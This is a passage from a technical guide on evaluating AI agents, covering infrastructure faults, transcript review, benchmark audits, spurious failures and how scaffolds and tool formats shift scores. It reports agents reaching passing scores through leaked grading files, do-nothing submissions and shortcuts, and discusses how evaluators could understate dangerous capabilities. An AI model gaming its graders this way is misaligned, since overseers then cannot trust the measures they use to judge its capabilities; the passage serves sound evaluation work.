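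As with token limits, whether the memory limit is friction depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about what a capable attacker could do, the limit is friction, because the attacker can rent a bigger server. Segato recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels don't differ detectably. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this meant a limit of three times the benchmark's recommended amount. He also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups match. On SWE-bench, whose software-repair tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory added only 1.54 points. All of these tests used Anthropic's own models, and models that work differently could gain more or less from extra memory.

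The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used the same method for version 4.0 in August 2026. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that did not change the scores. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which they report leading models now rarely or never reach.

Infrastructure errors can be far more common than in Anthropic's study. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) excluded about 27% of attempts from their analysis of 19 agents on Terminal-Bench, because crashes, login errors and similar faults had ended those attempts before the agent produced a result. Counting them as failures would have understated every agent's performance.

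### Reading transcripts after the run

A score can be badly misleading when nobody reads the transcripts, as UK AISI found with one of its hacking suites. Its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) examined 6,390 attempts by nine anonymised models at 71 tasks. The researchers first read a sample of failures by hand and noticed refusals, then plotted the length of every transcript. About 30% of the transcripts of one model, B4, ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in them were some version of an apology and a refusal. B4 usually typed the refusal into the command for submitting the secret. The scaffold replied that the answer was wrong, and B4 kept refusing in this way until the attempt ended. Across 710 attempts, B4 called the submission command 60,000 times.

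These attempts counted in the pass rate as failures to hack. The researchers concluded that they could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never really attempted. They also found that two other models had hardly used their reasoning mode, although the evaluators had set it to "high", and the pass rate would not have revealed this either.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in full, so the choice of sample matters. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, suggests looking at failures on tasks the model should have passed, tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results, and attempts that ended near a limit. Suspiciously short successful attempts are also worth checking, because the agent may have found a shortcut. A few transcripts should be read in full, but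 for many others the beginning and end are enough.

The next step is to count how often each fault occurs. A keyword search is quick and works well for standard error messages such as "command not found", but less well for behaviour. When Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed some refusals because models from different generations refuse in different words. For faults like this, evaluators often have a language model read each transcript and apply a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether the fault is present.

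Kirgis and colleagues advise starting from a broad question and narrowing it after reading examples. For the invoicing task, an evaluator might begin with "Did a tool fault cause the failure?" and end up with four conditions:

- The agent issued a command that was valid according to the tool's instructions.
- The tool returned an error, or cut off part of the output.
- The agent needed the missing information to reach the secret.
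- The agent did not obtain that information later by another route.

The judge marks the fault as present only if all four conditions hold. The third is the hardest to apply because it requires knowing the possible routes to the secret.

People then have to label some transcripts independently, preferably ones that nobody used while writing the rubric, and compare their labels with the judge's. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that have the fault. Recall is the share of faulty transcripts that the judge flags. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts. This is sensible, but the results need careful interpretation when a fault is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound transcripts. If half the transcripts are faulty, 90% of its flags will be right. If only 50 in a thousand are faulty, it will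 flag 45 of those and 95 sound ones, so only about a third of its flags will be right.

### Comparing passes with failures

A fault that appears in many failures did not necessarily cause them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how often it occurs in passes and in failures. Suppose an evaluator has 200 attempts, 80 passes and 120 failures, and finds two faults:

| Fault | Failures with it | Passes with it | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
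|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing Python package | 60 of 120 | 40 of 80 | 40% | 40% |
| Cut-off scan output | 60 of 120 | 4 of 80 | 6% | 56% |

The missing package and the cut-off scan output both occur in half of the failures. But agents that met the missing package succeeded just as often as the others, presumably by working around it. Agents whose scan output was cut off succeeded about a ninth as often as the others. This ratio of success rates is called a risk ratio.

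A fault can have a high risk ratio without causing failures. Large networks produce long scan outputs and are also harder to attack, so the second fault might only be a sign of a difficult task. Comparing attempts at the same task controls for difficulty, but agents that are already struggling may run more scans, which gives them more chances to encounter the fault. The surest test is to repair the fault and rerun the agents.

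Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* (2025) reports failures caused by the environment in the cybersecurity evaluation mentioned earlier, a set of hacking puzzles called InterCode. Using their transcript tool, Docent, the researchers found that GPT-4o had been calling packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%, eliminating about 30% of its failures. The version of the benchmark in the UK government's collection of tests, described in Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, includes extra packages that agents commonly need.

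### The τ-bench Airline audit

Kirgis and colleagues checked all 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using results from 13 leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They looked first for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse than weaker ones. The best agents should do best on a hard task, so the second pattern suggests that something is wrong with the answer key.

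They used these cases to write a rubric for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges decided whether an agent had complied with the airline's policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and if so, whether the benchmark had caused the failure. The researchers then checked each of the 50 tasks themselves and judged 25 of them faulty. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a customer's request to cancel a reservation without specifying which one. The other eight had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

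The researchers used a strict measure of success, the estimated chance that an agent would succeed five times out of five on a task, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a single attempt would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. Across the 13 models, this measure averaged 20.8% on the original benchmark and 40.0% after the researchers excluded the faulty tasks.

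The average doubled mostly because Kirgis and colleagues removed tasks that almost no agent could reliably pass, not because the agents performed better on any task. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks passed, and 40.0% over 25 tasks equals 10. The 25 faulty tasks had therefore contributed only 0.4 of a task, an average success rate of under 2%.

The rise in the average is poor evidence that the excluded tasks were faulty. Removing the 25 hardest tasks from a sound benchmark would also raise the average, and the researchers had used low success rates to find suspect tasks. The contradictory policies and the broken upgrade tool are better evidence. Anyone repeating such an audit should publish these details, as Kirgis and colleagues did, so that readers can check whether each exclusion was justified.

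The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so if the grader had not changed since Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested it, the agent would also have scored 38% when a task counted only if all five attempts succeeded. That is almost twice the original average of the 13 leading models. The benchmark gave credit for doing nothing on some tasks while making others nearly impossible.

### Excluding a task or repairing it

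Excluding faulty tasks changes what the benchmark tests. Five of the nine policy conflicts in τ-bench involved cancellations and three involved compensation certificates, so the remaining 25 tasks give less weight to deciding who is entitled to either. The score is also noisier because each task is now worth 4 percentage points instead of 2. The 40.0% is a fairer measure of performance on the remaining tasks, but it doesn't show what the agents would have scored on correct versions of the removed tasks.

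Repairing faulty tasks takes more work than deleting them, but it avoids the change in difficulty that deletion can cause. Buchanan and colleagues, with the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the grader's requirements. Twelve had broken because outside software or websites had changed, and eight had inadequate resources or other environment problems. Some tasks had more than one fault. Deleting all 28 would have made the benchmark easier, because 19 of them were hard and only 2 were easy.

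The repairs changed success rates on individual tasks by very different amounts:

| Task | Parts revised | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Grader | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, grader and resources | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and grader | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| gpt2-codegolf | Memory | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

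On the first three tasks, the grader had often rejected valid solutions. The last task became harder to pass. A fault in its original environment had left the grader without the correct answer, so the grader had accepted bad solutions.

Across 19 agents, overall scores moved by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. This stability is reassuring for somebody choosing the best coding agent, but much less so for a developer who has to show that a model is below a fixed capability threshold. A 12-point error could put the model on the wrong side of that threshold without changing its rank.

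When the instructions and the grader disagree, a maintainer can add the grader's requirements to the instructions or change the grader to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues mostly preferred to change the grader, because stating the requirements can give away part of the solution. In one database task, however, the grader's requirement was reasonable but missing from the prompt, so they added it.

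Evaluators sometimes have to exclude tasks. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because models refused them. Removing refused tasks may be fine for a benchmark of general computer work, but in a hacking evaluation they are likely to be the most dangerous tasks, and removing them would leave the least informative part of the test.

### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

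After the evaluator has repaired the tasks, some failures will remain that are partly the agent's doing. In 2024, METR proposed sorting these into spurious and real failures. A failure is spurious if it is unrelated to the underlying capability, a small fix would remove it, and the same fix would work on nearly every other task. Examples include a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of something it learned earlier.

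METR calls the intermediate cases tradeoffs. They are easy to fix for the task at hand, but the fix could cause trouble on other tasks. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on this task but lead to careless mistakes on another. METR also counts a browsing tool's inability to display one particular website as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because an evaluator who adds special code for that site may only be fitting the agent to the test.

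The procedure requires two sets of tasks. On a development set, the evaluator improves the agent until they have fixed the main causes of failure or made a serious but unsuccessful attempt to. The evaluator then runs the agent on a separate test set and corrects spurious failures, but not real ones. For tradeoffs, the evaluator can either correct them during the test or work on them only in the development set and accept any that remain.

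METR allows three ways of correcting a spurious failure: fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching it and letting the agent continue, or counting the attempt as a success. The last option is risky on long tasks. If the scaffold crashed at step 3 of the 20-step invoicing attack, counting the attempt as a success means assuming that the agent would have managed the other 17 steps.

Telling spurious failures from real ones takes judgement. METR suggests that a failure caused by the model's habits is probably spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if it keeps happening in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes it must wait for a human's approval has a bad habit, while one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the cost of a plan is bad at estimating. METR described its guidelines as informed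 guesses, and had not yet used them in a full evaluation or tested whether the categories behave as it expected.

Mistakes in sorting failures can make the score too high or too low. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 100 attempts, and the evaluator judges 20 of the 70 failures spurious and counts them as successes, for a score of 50%. If 10 of those 20 came from a lack of skill, the score should have been 40%. If the evaluator was right about the 20 but missed another 10 spurious failures, the score should have been 60%. When a low score would help to justify a release, missing spurious failures is the more dangerous mistake, and the developer has an incentive to make it.

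METR's rules account for this incentive by treating a noticeable drop in score after an evaluator excludes or reruns attempts as evidence of gaming. An evaluator may dismiss a success as spurious, alter the task and run it again only if the agent or task code has a clear bug or new human attempts show that the task has become easier.

Reruns can also inflate a score. An agent that succeeds half the time will fail about 50 of 100 attempts. If the evaluator wrongly blames 20 of those failures on a tool fault and reruns only them, about 10 will pass by luck, and the score will rise to about 60% although the agent is no better. Rerunning every attempt at the affected tasks, including the ones that passed, avoids this.

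### Passes need the same inspection

Some passes come from leaked answers or from shortcuts that bypass the skill being tested. Zhu, Jin and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them, because it had access to the files used to grade it. Their result doesn't show that agents on the leaderboard had done this.

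Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried to measure how much such leaks affect scores. In 2026 it reran SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of software repairs, after hiding the projects' later history and blocking most network access. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 9.1. Blocking the network may also have prevented some legitimate research, so 9.1 points is a rough estimate of the effect of leaked answers. The difference between the models still suggests that an evaluator can't correct for leaks by subtracting the same amount from every score.

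A pass can be valid even if the agent took an unexpected route. If an agent obtains the invoicing secret through a flaw in the login page that the evaluator never noticed, it has still broken into the website, so the pass should stand. The evaluator can tell only from the transcript whether the agent did this or found a copy of the secret on its own workstation.

### Objections to relying on transcripts

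Evaluators can prevent many faults with simple checks when they build a benchmark, but not all of them. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the free marks in τ-bench within an hour, and a careful reader could have found the contradictory policies before anyone ran a model. But Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated auditing and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release, and 28 of its tasks, nearly a third, still needed revision. Outside changes had broken twelve of them, and no review at the time could have caught some of those changes. Regularly rerunning the reference solutions detects most faults of that kind, but it won't detect a grader that rejects valid solutions nobody had thought of. Better agents will find more of those solutions. Kirgis and colleagues make the same argument about shortcuts.

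A more serious objection is that the model judges who read the transcripts make mistakes too, so the evaluator has only moved the problem. The τ-bench audit allows a direct comparison, because Kirgis and colleagues set their own manual review against the two model judges and against an earlier manual review by a team at Amazon:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also faulty in the manual review | Sound tasks flagged | Faulty tasks missed |
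|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The judges missed few faulty tasks but flagged far too many sound ones. Excluding every task that GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 of the 25 sound tasks. Having people check only the flagged tasks would have reduced their workload from 50 tasks to 35, but they would have missed two faulty ones. The judges' recall may be overstated, because the researchers ran them before completing the manual review and could have been influenced by the judges' flags.

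Buchanan and colleagues had less success with their automated auditor on Terminal-Bench. It flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually revised, along with 15 others. This result probably overstates the auditor's performance, since its reports had helped the maintainers decide what to revise. In a later trial on 34 tasks from a different collection, people confirmed 12 of its 14 flags, but they also found faults it had missed, including an incorrect reference answer and a grader that gave different results on identical work.

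Kirgis and colleagues reply that checking a transcript for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a competent judge. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than the extra attempts the same money would buy. This second argument seems right when the evaluator suspects a systematic fault, because more attempts would not reveal it. It is less clearly right for a well-tested benchmark with only a few attempts per task.

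People also disagree. Amazon's team and Kirgis and colleagues both checked the airline tasks by hand but reached different conclusions about nine of the 50. An evaluator can report the score with and without disputed tasks like these. If a conclusion holds in only one of the two cases, it depends on whose reading of the airline's policy is correct.

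## Changing the tools to test whether familiarity drives the score

A transcript can show that a scaffold rejected a call, but not whether the model would have solved the task with tools it knew better. An evaluator has to change the tools and rerun the task to find that out.

### Where familiarity comes from

Developers train their models on particular tools, and the tools differ between companies. The best-documented difference is in file editing. Suppose a model has to change a port number in a settings file from 80 to 8080. It can make the same change with either of two tools. With a string-replacement tool, the model supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool swaps them. With a patch tool, the model copies a few surrounding lines, then marks the old line with a minus sign and the new one with a plus sign.

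Heule and Katz, who work on Cursor's coding agent, report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to write patches, while Anthropic trains its own on string replacement. They find that a model can use the other company's format but spends extra reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes, so Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on. They publish no figures for the size of the effect.

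OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* gives similar advice. It strongly recommends the company's exact patch tool because OpenAI trained the model on that format. Developers who replace terminal commands with dedicated tools get the best results when the names, arguments and outputs stay close to those of the original commands. The guide also recommends shortening long outputs by cutting the middle and keeping the beginning and end. A scaffold that keeps only the beginning therefore shows the model an unfamiliar output format, besides hiding information.

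Some scaffolds match the edit tool to the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, reports that OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool and other models a string-replacement tool. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that another agent, Aider, has 13 edit formats and picks one to suit the model. An evaluator whose scaffold has only one edit tool will give some models a tool they were trained on and others an unfamiliar one.

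Models also pick up habits from ordinary text about software. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated GitHub search tool that did not support GitHub's usual syntax for searching by user. Agents often used that syntax anyway.

### How to run the test

The evaluator changes a tool's name, format or availability while keeping what it does, then reruns the same tasks with the same model. In the invoicing task, this could mean renaming the file editor, or removing the Python tool but leaving Python installed on the workstation. If the score falls, the evaluator adds a sentence or two of instructions about the new tool and reruns the tasks. A recovery suggests that the model had the skill and scored lower only because of old habits. If the score stays low, the instructions may not be enough to overcome those habits, or the new tool may be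 harder to use.

A fall in the score is also weak evidence of whether the original score was too low, because it shows only that the original tool suited the model better than the replacement. To test a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, it is more useful to replace the test's tool with the one the model was trained with and check whether the score rises.

### Rewriting the same tools in 31 ways

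Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, ran this test on nine open models. They simulated devices and services such as thermostats, car controls and calendars, with 168 tools and 2,748 requests. They then rewrote the tools in 31 ways and tested every model with every version. Software translated each call back into an action of the original tools, so the same actions remained possible in every version. An attempt passed only if the model carried out exactly the right actions. If a call did not fit the current version, the model received an error message and could try again.

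Small changes to individual tools had little effect on scores. Removing descriptions, reordering arguments and adding a prefix to each tool's name left all nine models close to their original scores. Replacing the names with meaningless codes lowered only the smallest Qwen2.5 model's score.

Merging tools hurt performance more. In the fully merged version, a single tool called "execute" replaced all of a device's tools, and the model had to name the action in an argument. This reduced success by a median of 19 points. The largest losses came when one action took several calls. In the "transaction" version, the model had to open a transaction, set each argument in a separate call and then commit the result. In the "discovery" version, it had to request a list of methods before using any of them. Success on these versions fell sharply for most of the older models, often to near zero, but not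 for the two newer Qwen3.5 models.

Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the losses of one small model, Qwen3-4B. They first added a one-sentence instruction about each version. Separately, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of seven versions, which included the original and the three costly versions below:

| Version of the tools | Success at first | With one-sentence instruction | After training on the mixture |
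|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | – | 81% |
| Fully merged | 36% | 64% | 79% |
| Transaction | 28% | 34% | 62% |
| Discovery | 7% | 52% | 75% |

The instruction recovered about two thirds of the loss from merging and from discovery, but only about an eighth of the loss from transactions. Setting a thermostat takes five calls in the transaction version and one in the original, so some of that loss is probably due to the extra calls rather than unfamiliarity.

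In another experiment, they separated form from judgement more directly by rerunning the test with a lenient scaffold, which carried out a badly formed call whenever it could identify the right action. It helped most in the fully merged version, where the Qwen3 and smaller Qwen2.5 models had kept calling the original tools by name. Those models had chosen the right action and failed only on the form of the call. Any evaluator who controls the scaffold can run the same check.

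Qwen3-4B still struggled with the hard versions after training on only the original tools. In a further experiment with seven versions, training helped with new combinations of the changes the model had practised, but not with new kinds of change. Even thorough training on one set of tools may therefore not prepare a model for the different tools an evaluator uses.

Liu and colleagues also tested two newer commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on thirteen versions, and each model's score varied by 32 points. Both did worst when the scaffold presented the tools for every device at once, and better on the multi-step versions that the older models failed.

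These were mostly household requests needing one to six actions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to hacking. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on four established tool-use benchmarks. On three of them, merging tools or combining several changes lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 26 to 67 points, while changing individual tools lowered it by at most 10. But the software in these runs discarded invalid calls without an error message, which would make the losses larger than in a normal scaffold.

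A pilot can be small, because about a hundred tasks per version ranked the versions by difficulty in nearly the same order as the full set, with a correlation of 0.81. Rankings based on giving the model simple instructions instead of real tasks were less reliable, with a correlation of 0.57.

### False descriptions and old names

A changed tool at least tends to produce an error when the model misuses it. A wrong description may not. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, ran ten models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's native scaffold, and altered one input at a time. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, they compared several ways of tampering with the tools:

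| Change | Trials | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a tool's description so that it is false | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Remove an option from a tool | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points |
| Add a tool that does not exist | 23 | 4.3 points |

In one trial, the new description of a file reader falsely claimed that it could open only certain types of file. The tool still worked, so nothing showed the model that the description was wrong. The samples are tiny, and the drops correspond to a net loss of four tasks for false descriptions and one for each of the other changes. This also tests bad documentation more than familiarity, but it gives evaluators a reason to check that their tool descriptions are accurate, because searching for error messages won't find this fault.

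The strongest evidence that models rely on old tool names comes from models fine-tuned on recordings of tool use, like the small shopping agent whose score collapsed when Gu and colleagues renamed its actions. In examples from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained this way kept calling an old tool after the researchers introduced a replacement, while a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes switched. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that small models choose tools largely by name. They do better with plausible names than with random ones, and best with names that match the tools' functions.

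### Removing tools from a hacking evaluation

Seah and colleagues tested the effect of tool availability on tasks much closer to the invoicing example. NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, published the exercise in January 2026. UK AISI led the cybersecurity half and ran the evaluations with the EU AI Office and Australia. They used two openly released models, anonymised as Model E and Model F, on the 79 hacking puzzles of Intercode CTF and the 40 harder tasks of Cybench. Each model made ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and tools for running terminal commands and Python scripts. The institutes then varied one setting at a time.

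For the tool test, the researchers removed either the Python tool or the terminal tools. Both languages stayed installed on the agent's computer, and the prompt still listed the missing tool as available. Success fell slightly, and Model E was affected most by losing the terminal tools, but neither removal had a statistically significant effect. The agents mostly found simple workarounds. Without the Python tool, they ran Python from the terminal, and without the terminal tools, they ran terminal commands from Python scripts.

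The workarounds used many more tokens. Removing the Python tool raised total token use on Intercode by 604 million for Model E and 372 million for Model F, or roughly 760,000 and 470,000 extra tokens per attempt. Seah and colleagues describe these as 13-fold and 120-fold increases. The second multiple looks too high, because they also report that Model F reached the token limit in about 4% of its Intercode runs with all its tools. Even if the 4% refers only to failed runs, those runs alone would have used about 34 million tokens, so an extra 372 million would be at most a twelvefold rise. The increase is large on either calculation, and with a budget of a few hundred thousand tokens, removing the tool could well have reduced the score.

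Other researchers have also found that scores stay stable while token use varies. After Xu and colleagues altered Hunyuan-3-High's inputs, its successful attempts used 73% more tokens on average. A few very long attempts accounted for the increase, so the median barely changed. Vats and Golev changed the whole scaffold in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* and found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, but success rates by no more than 8 points.

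Seah and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against tooling friction than it first appears. The agents switched between familiar tools and never had to learn a new one. The researchers suggest harsher tests, such as uninstalling Python. Their margins of error were also wide, so there could be a moderate effect even though they found no significant one.

### The other settings in the exercise

The researchers tried two alternative prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one that also included a worked example, but neither helped. On Intercode, Model E scored 67.5% with the original prompt and about 62% and 63% with the alternatives, while Model F scored 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8%. On Cybench, both models stayed at around 10% or below. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of the prompts.

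Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter for Model E. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 led Model E to try more than twice as many distinct actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly reacted, possibly because its other settings limited the randomness. (The published list of key findings swaps the two models here, but the detailed results and the statistical analysis both identify Model E as the sensitive one.)

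Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and both models had stopped improving before 1 million. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but this doesn't show that the budget was too small, because the model often repeated itself. In 28.9% of its attempts, it made the same call at least three times in a row. Model F did this in 12.4% of attempts and usually stopped long before it reached the limit. Both models are fairly weak, and newer ones can make better use of larger budgets.

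About half of the Intercode tasks had mixed results across ten attempts (45 of 79 for Model F and 39 for Model E), so a single attempt would have been unreliable. Repeated attempts made the overall score more precise, but only a little after the fifth.

### What a keyword search can establish

The researchers also looked for faults in the test environment by searching the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found these phrases in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's.

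Based on the scores from the prompt experiment, if all of those failures had been successes, Model F's score would have risen from roughly 57% to 74% and Model E's from 68% to 72%, putting Model F ahead. This is an extreme case, not an estimate, but it shows that the faults could affect a comparison between the models.

The search can't establish that they did. Both models worked on the same puzzles in the same environment, so a threefold difference between them must come partly from what the agents did or wrote. An agent can cause its own timeout by starting a calculation that is too slow to finish in time, or write "timeout" while speculating about why something went wrong. The search also misses silent faults, such as a wrong file that opens normally. When the researchers had a language model scan the transcripts instead, it found a broadly similar pattern of environment problems for both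 models, including missing or unusable files in about half of all runs.

A keyword search is still a good way to choose transcripts to read. On Intercode task 7, both models failed all ten attempts. In the transcripts, the agent could not download a file because the test computer failed to look up the website's address. The researchers could open the same file in an ordinary browser, which is strong evidence of a fault in the environment.

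On task 79, the prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues report that this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail, and recommend leaving such results out of the assessment. But listing the folder revealed the correct name, so an agent could have recovered. Correcting the prompt and rerunning all ten attempts would show how many of the four failures the mistake caused.

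### Broken calls, invented tools and translated names

Malformed calls were not a major problem for either model. Only 6.3% of Model F's cases and 2.8% of Model E's had errors in more than half of their tool calls. But Model F called a nonexistent tool in 33% of its attempts, compared with 2% for Model E. Model E invented tools with names such as "boring" and "person in charge". Model F's calls to nonexistent tools mostly used a single name, "unknown", which may be the software's label for calls it cannot read. If so, many of these calls were badly formatted rather than invented, and a scaffold more tolerant of formatting errors might have made some of them work.

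One of Model E's transcripts raises a similar doubt. The agent complained that the system was not responding to its calls, wrote out a call to the tool for giving up, and then did the same again. Seah and colleagues present this as stagnant reasoning. It could also mean that the scaffold did not recognise the call, in which case the agent's complaint was correct.

Singapore led the other half of the exercise, which changed some tools by translating them. It tested whether two further models, A and B, would commit fraud or leak private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In the Telugu version of the information-leak tasks, Model A failed to call tools or carry out the task properly about 14% of the time, compared with 1.3% in English. For Model B, the figures were 18% and 11.6%. One cause was that translators had written people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks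 and the tools, but the agents sometimes converted a name back into English letters, so the tool found no match.

These failures affected a safety score. On some harmless tasks, the graders counted an agent's inability to use the tools as a failure, alongside real leaks of private information, so an agent that used the tools poorly could look unsafe. On a malicious request, the same inability might prevent harm that a more capable agent would cause. Seah and colleagues note that frequent technical failures made it hard to predict how safely the agents would behave once they became more capable.

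### A native scaffold against a plain terminal

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, compared OpenAI's own scaffold with a much simpler one. It used SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software-repair tasks in four programming languages. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and in Terminus-2, which offers only a terminal:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Difference | OpenAI's own figure |
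|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points | 52.4% |

The two smaller models gained most from the native scaffold. GPT-5.4 nano was 13.1 points behind the full model in Terminus-2 but only 2.6 points behind in Codex CLI, so the Terminus-2 scores alone would have made it look much less capable than it was. The full model's 4.2-point difference between scaffolds is less certain. If each model made one attempt per task, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone.

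This comparison does not isolate familiarity, because the two scaffolds differ in many ways. Besides OpenAI's patch tool, Codex CLI has OpenAI's prompt, a planning tool, and methods for shortening outputs and summarising long conversations. Any of these could help a small model, even one that had never seen them. Terminals are also familiar to OpenAI's models. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says it trained the model mainly with a terminal tool.

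The gap between the Codex CLI scores and OpenAI's own figures has other possible causes. CAIS hid the projects' version histories and blocked GitHub to keep agents from looking up the published fixes. OpenAI may have used different precautions, prompts or settings.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, almost the same as Anthropic's 51.6%. These scores suggest that Terminus-2 is not simply a bad scaffold, and they are consistent with some models depending more on their native tools than others. But CAIS did not run the Claude models in Anthropic's own scaffold, so other differences between its tests and Anthropic's could also have affected the comparison.

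Adding only the patch tool to Terminus-2 would be a cleaner experiment. If GPT-5.4 nano then recovered most of the 14.7 points it lost, the edit format would be the likely cause. If it recovered almost none, the evaluator would next examine the prompt and how the scaffold manages long conversations.

### Which models and tasks are most sensitive

Small models, older models and models fine-tuned on recordings of one set of tools seem to be the most sensitive to changes in tools. More capable models are usually less sensitive, but not always. Claude Opus 4.8 had trouble with Pi's edit tool when older Anthropic models did not, and GPT-6 Luna lost many points on some versions of Liu and colleagues' tools. A developer's heavier training on its own tools could plausibly make a newer model worse with other tools. Evaluators should therefore test each new model rather than assume the problem has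 gone away.

Tasks are most sensitive to tool changes when the agent can act only through specialised tools, especially if one action takes several calls that depend on each other. Hacking puzzles with a terminal seem less sensitive to the loss of a single tool, because there are usually several ways to run the same command. Software repair falls somewhere in between, because an agent that struggles with an edit tool can often change the file from the terminal, though this takes more steps.

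Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. An evaluator who responds to tooling friction by adding every tool that might help could therefore lower the agent's success rate.

None of these experiments tested a leading model on difficult hacking tasks while changing its tools in a controlled way, which is the case that matters most for a dangerous-capability claim. Until one does, the cautious course is to run at least a pilot with the tools the model was trained with. If the score rises, the higher score is the better guide to what an attacker could do, since an attacker can also use tools such as Codex CLI, which is open source.

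## Running the same model in several scaffolds

Changing one tool at a time leaves the rest of the scaffold unchanged. To measure how much the whole scaffold contributes to a score, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same tasks in more than one scaffold, and preferably repeat this with several models.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model attempts every task in every scaffold. Suppose two invented models get these success rates on the same hundred tasks:

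| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 55% |

An evaluator who ran only A in X and B in Y would conclude that B is better by 15 points. The full grid shows that A gains 20 points from the switch to Y and B gains 5, so B leads in X and A leads in Y. If both models had gained 10 points, the choice of scaffold would have changed the scores but not the ranking. Statisticians call unequal gains like these an interaction.

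In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues recommend a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds. They would hold constant the order of the tasks, the environment, the grading script, the model's settings and the rules for stopping. They ran a larger grid themselves, with three scaffolds of their own and 100 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each attempted twice:

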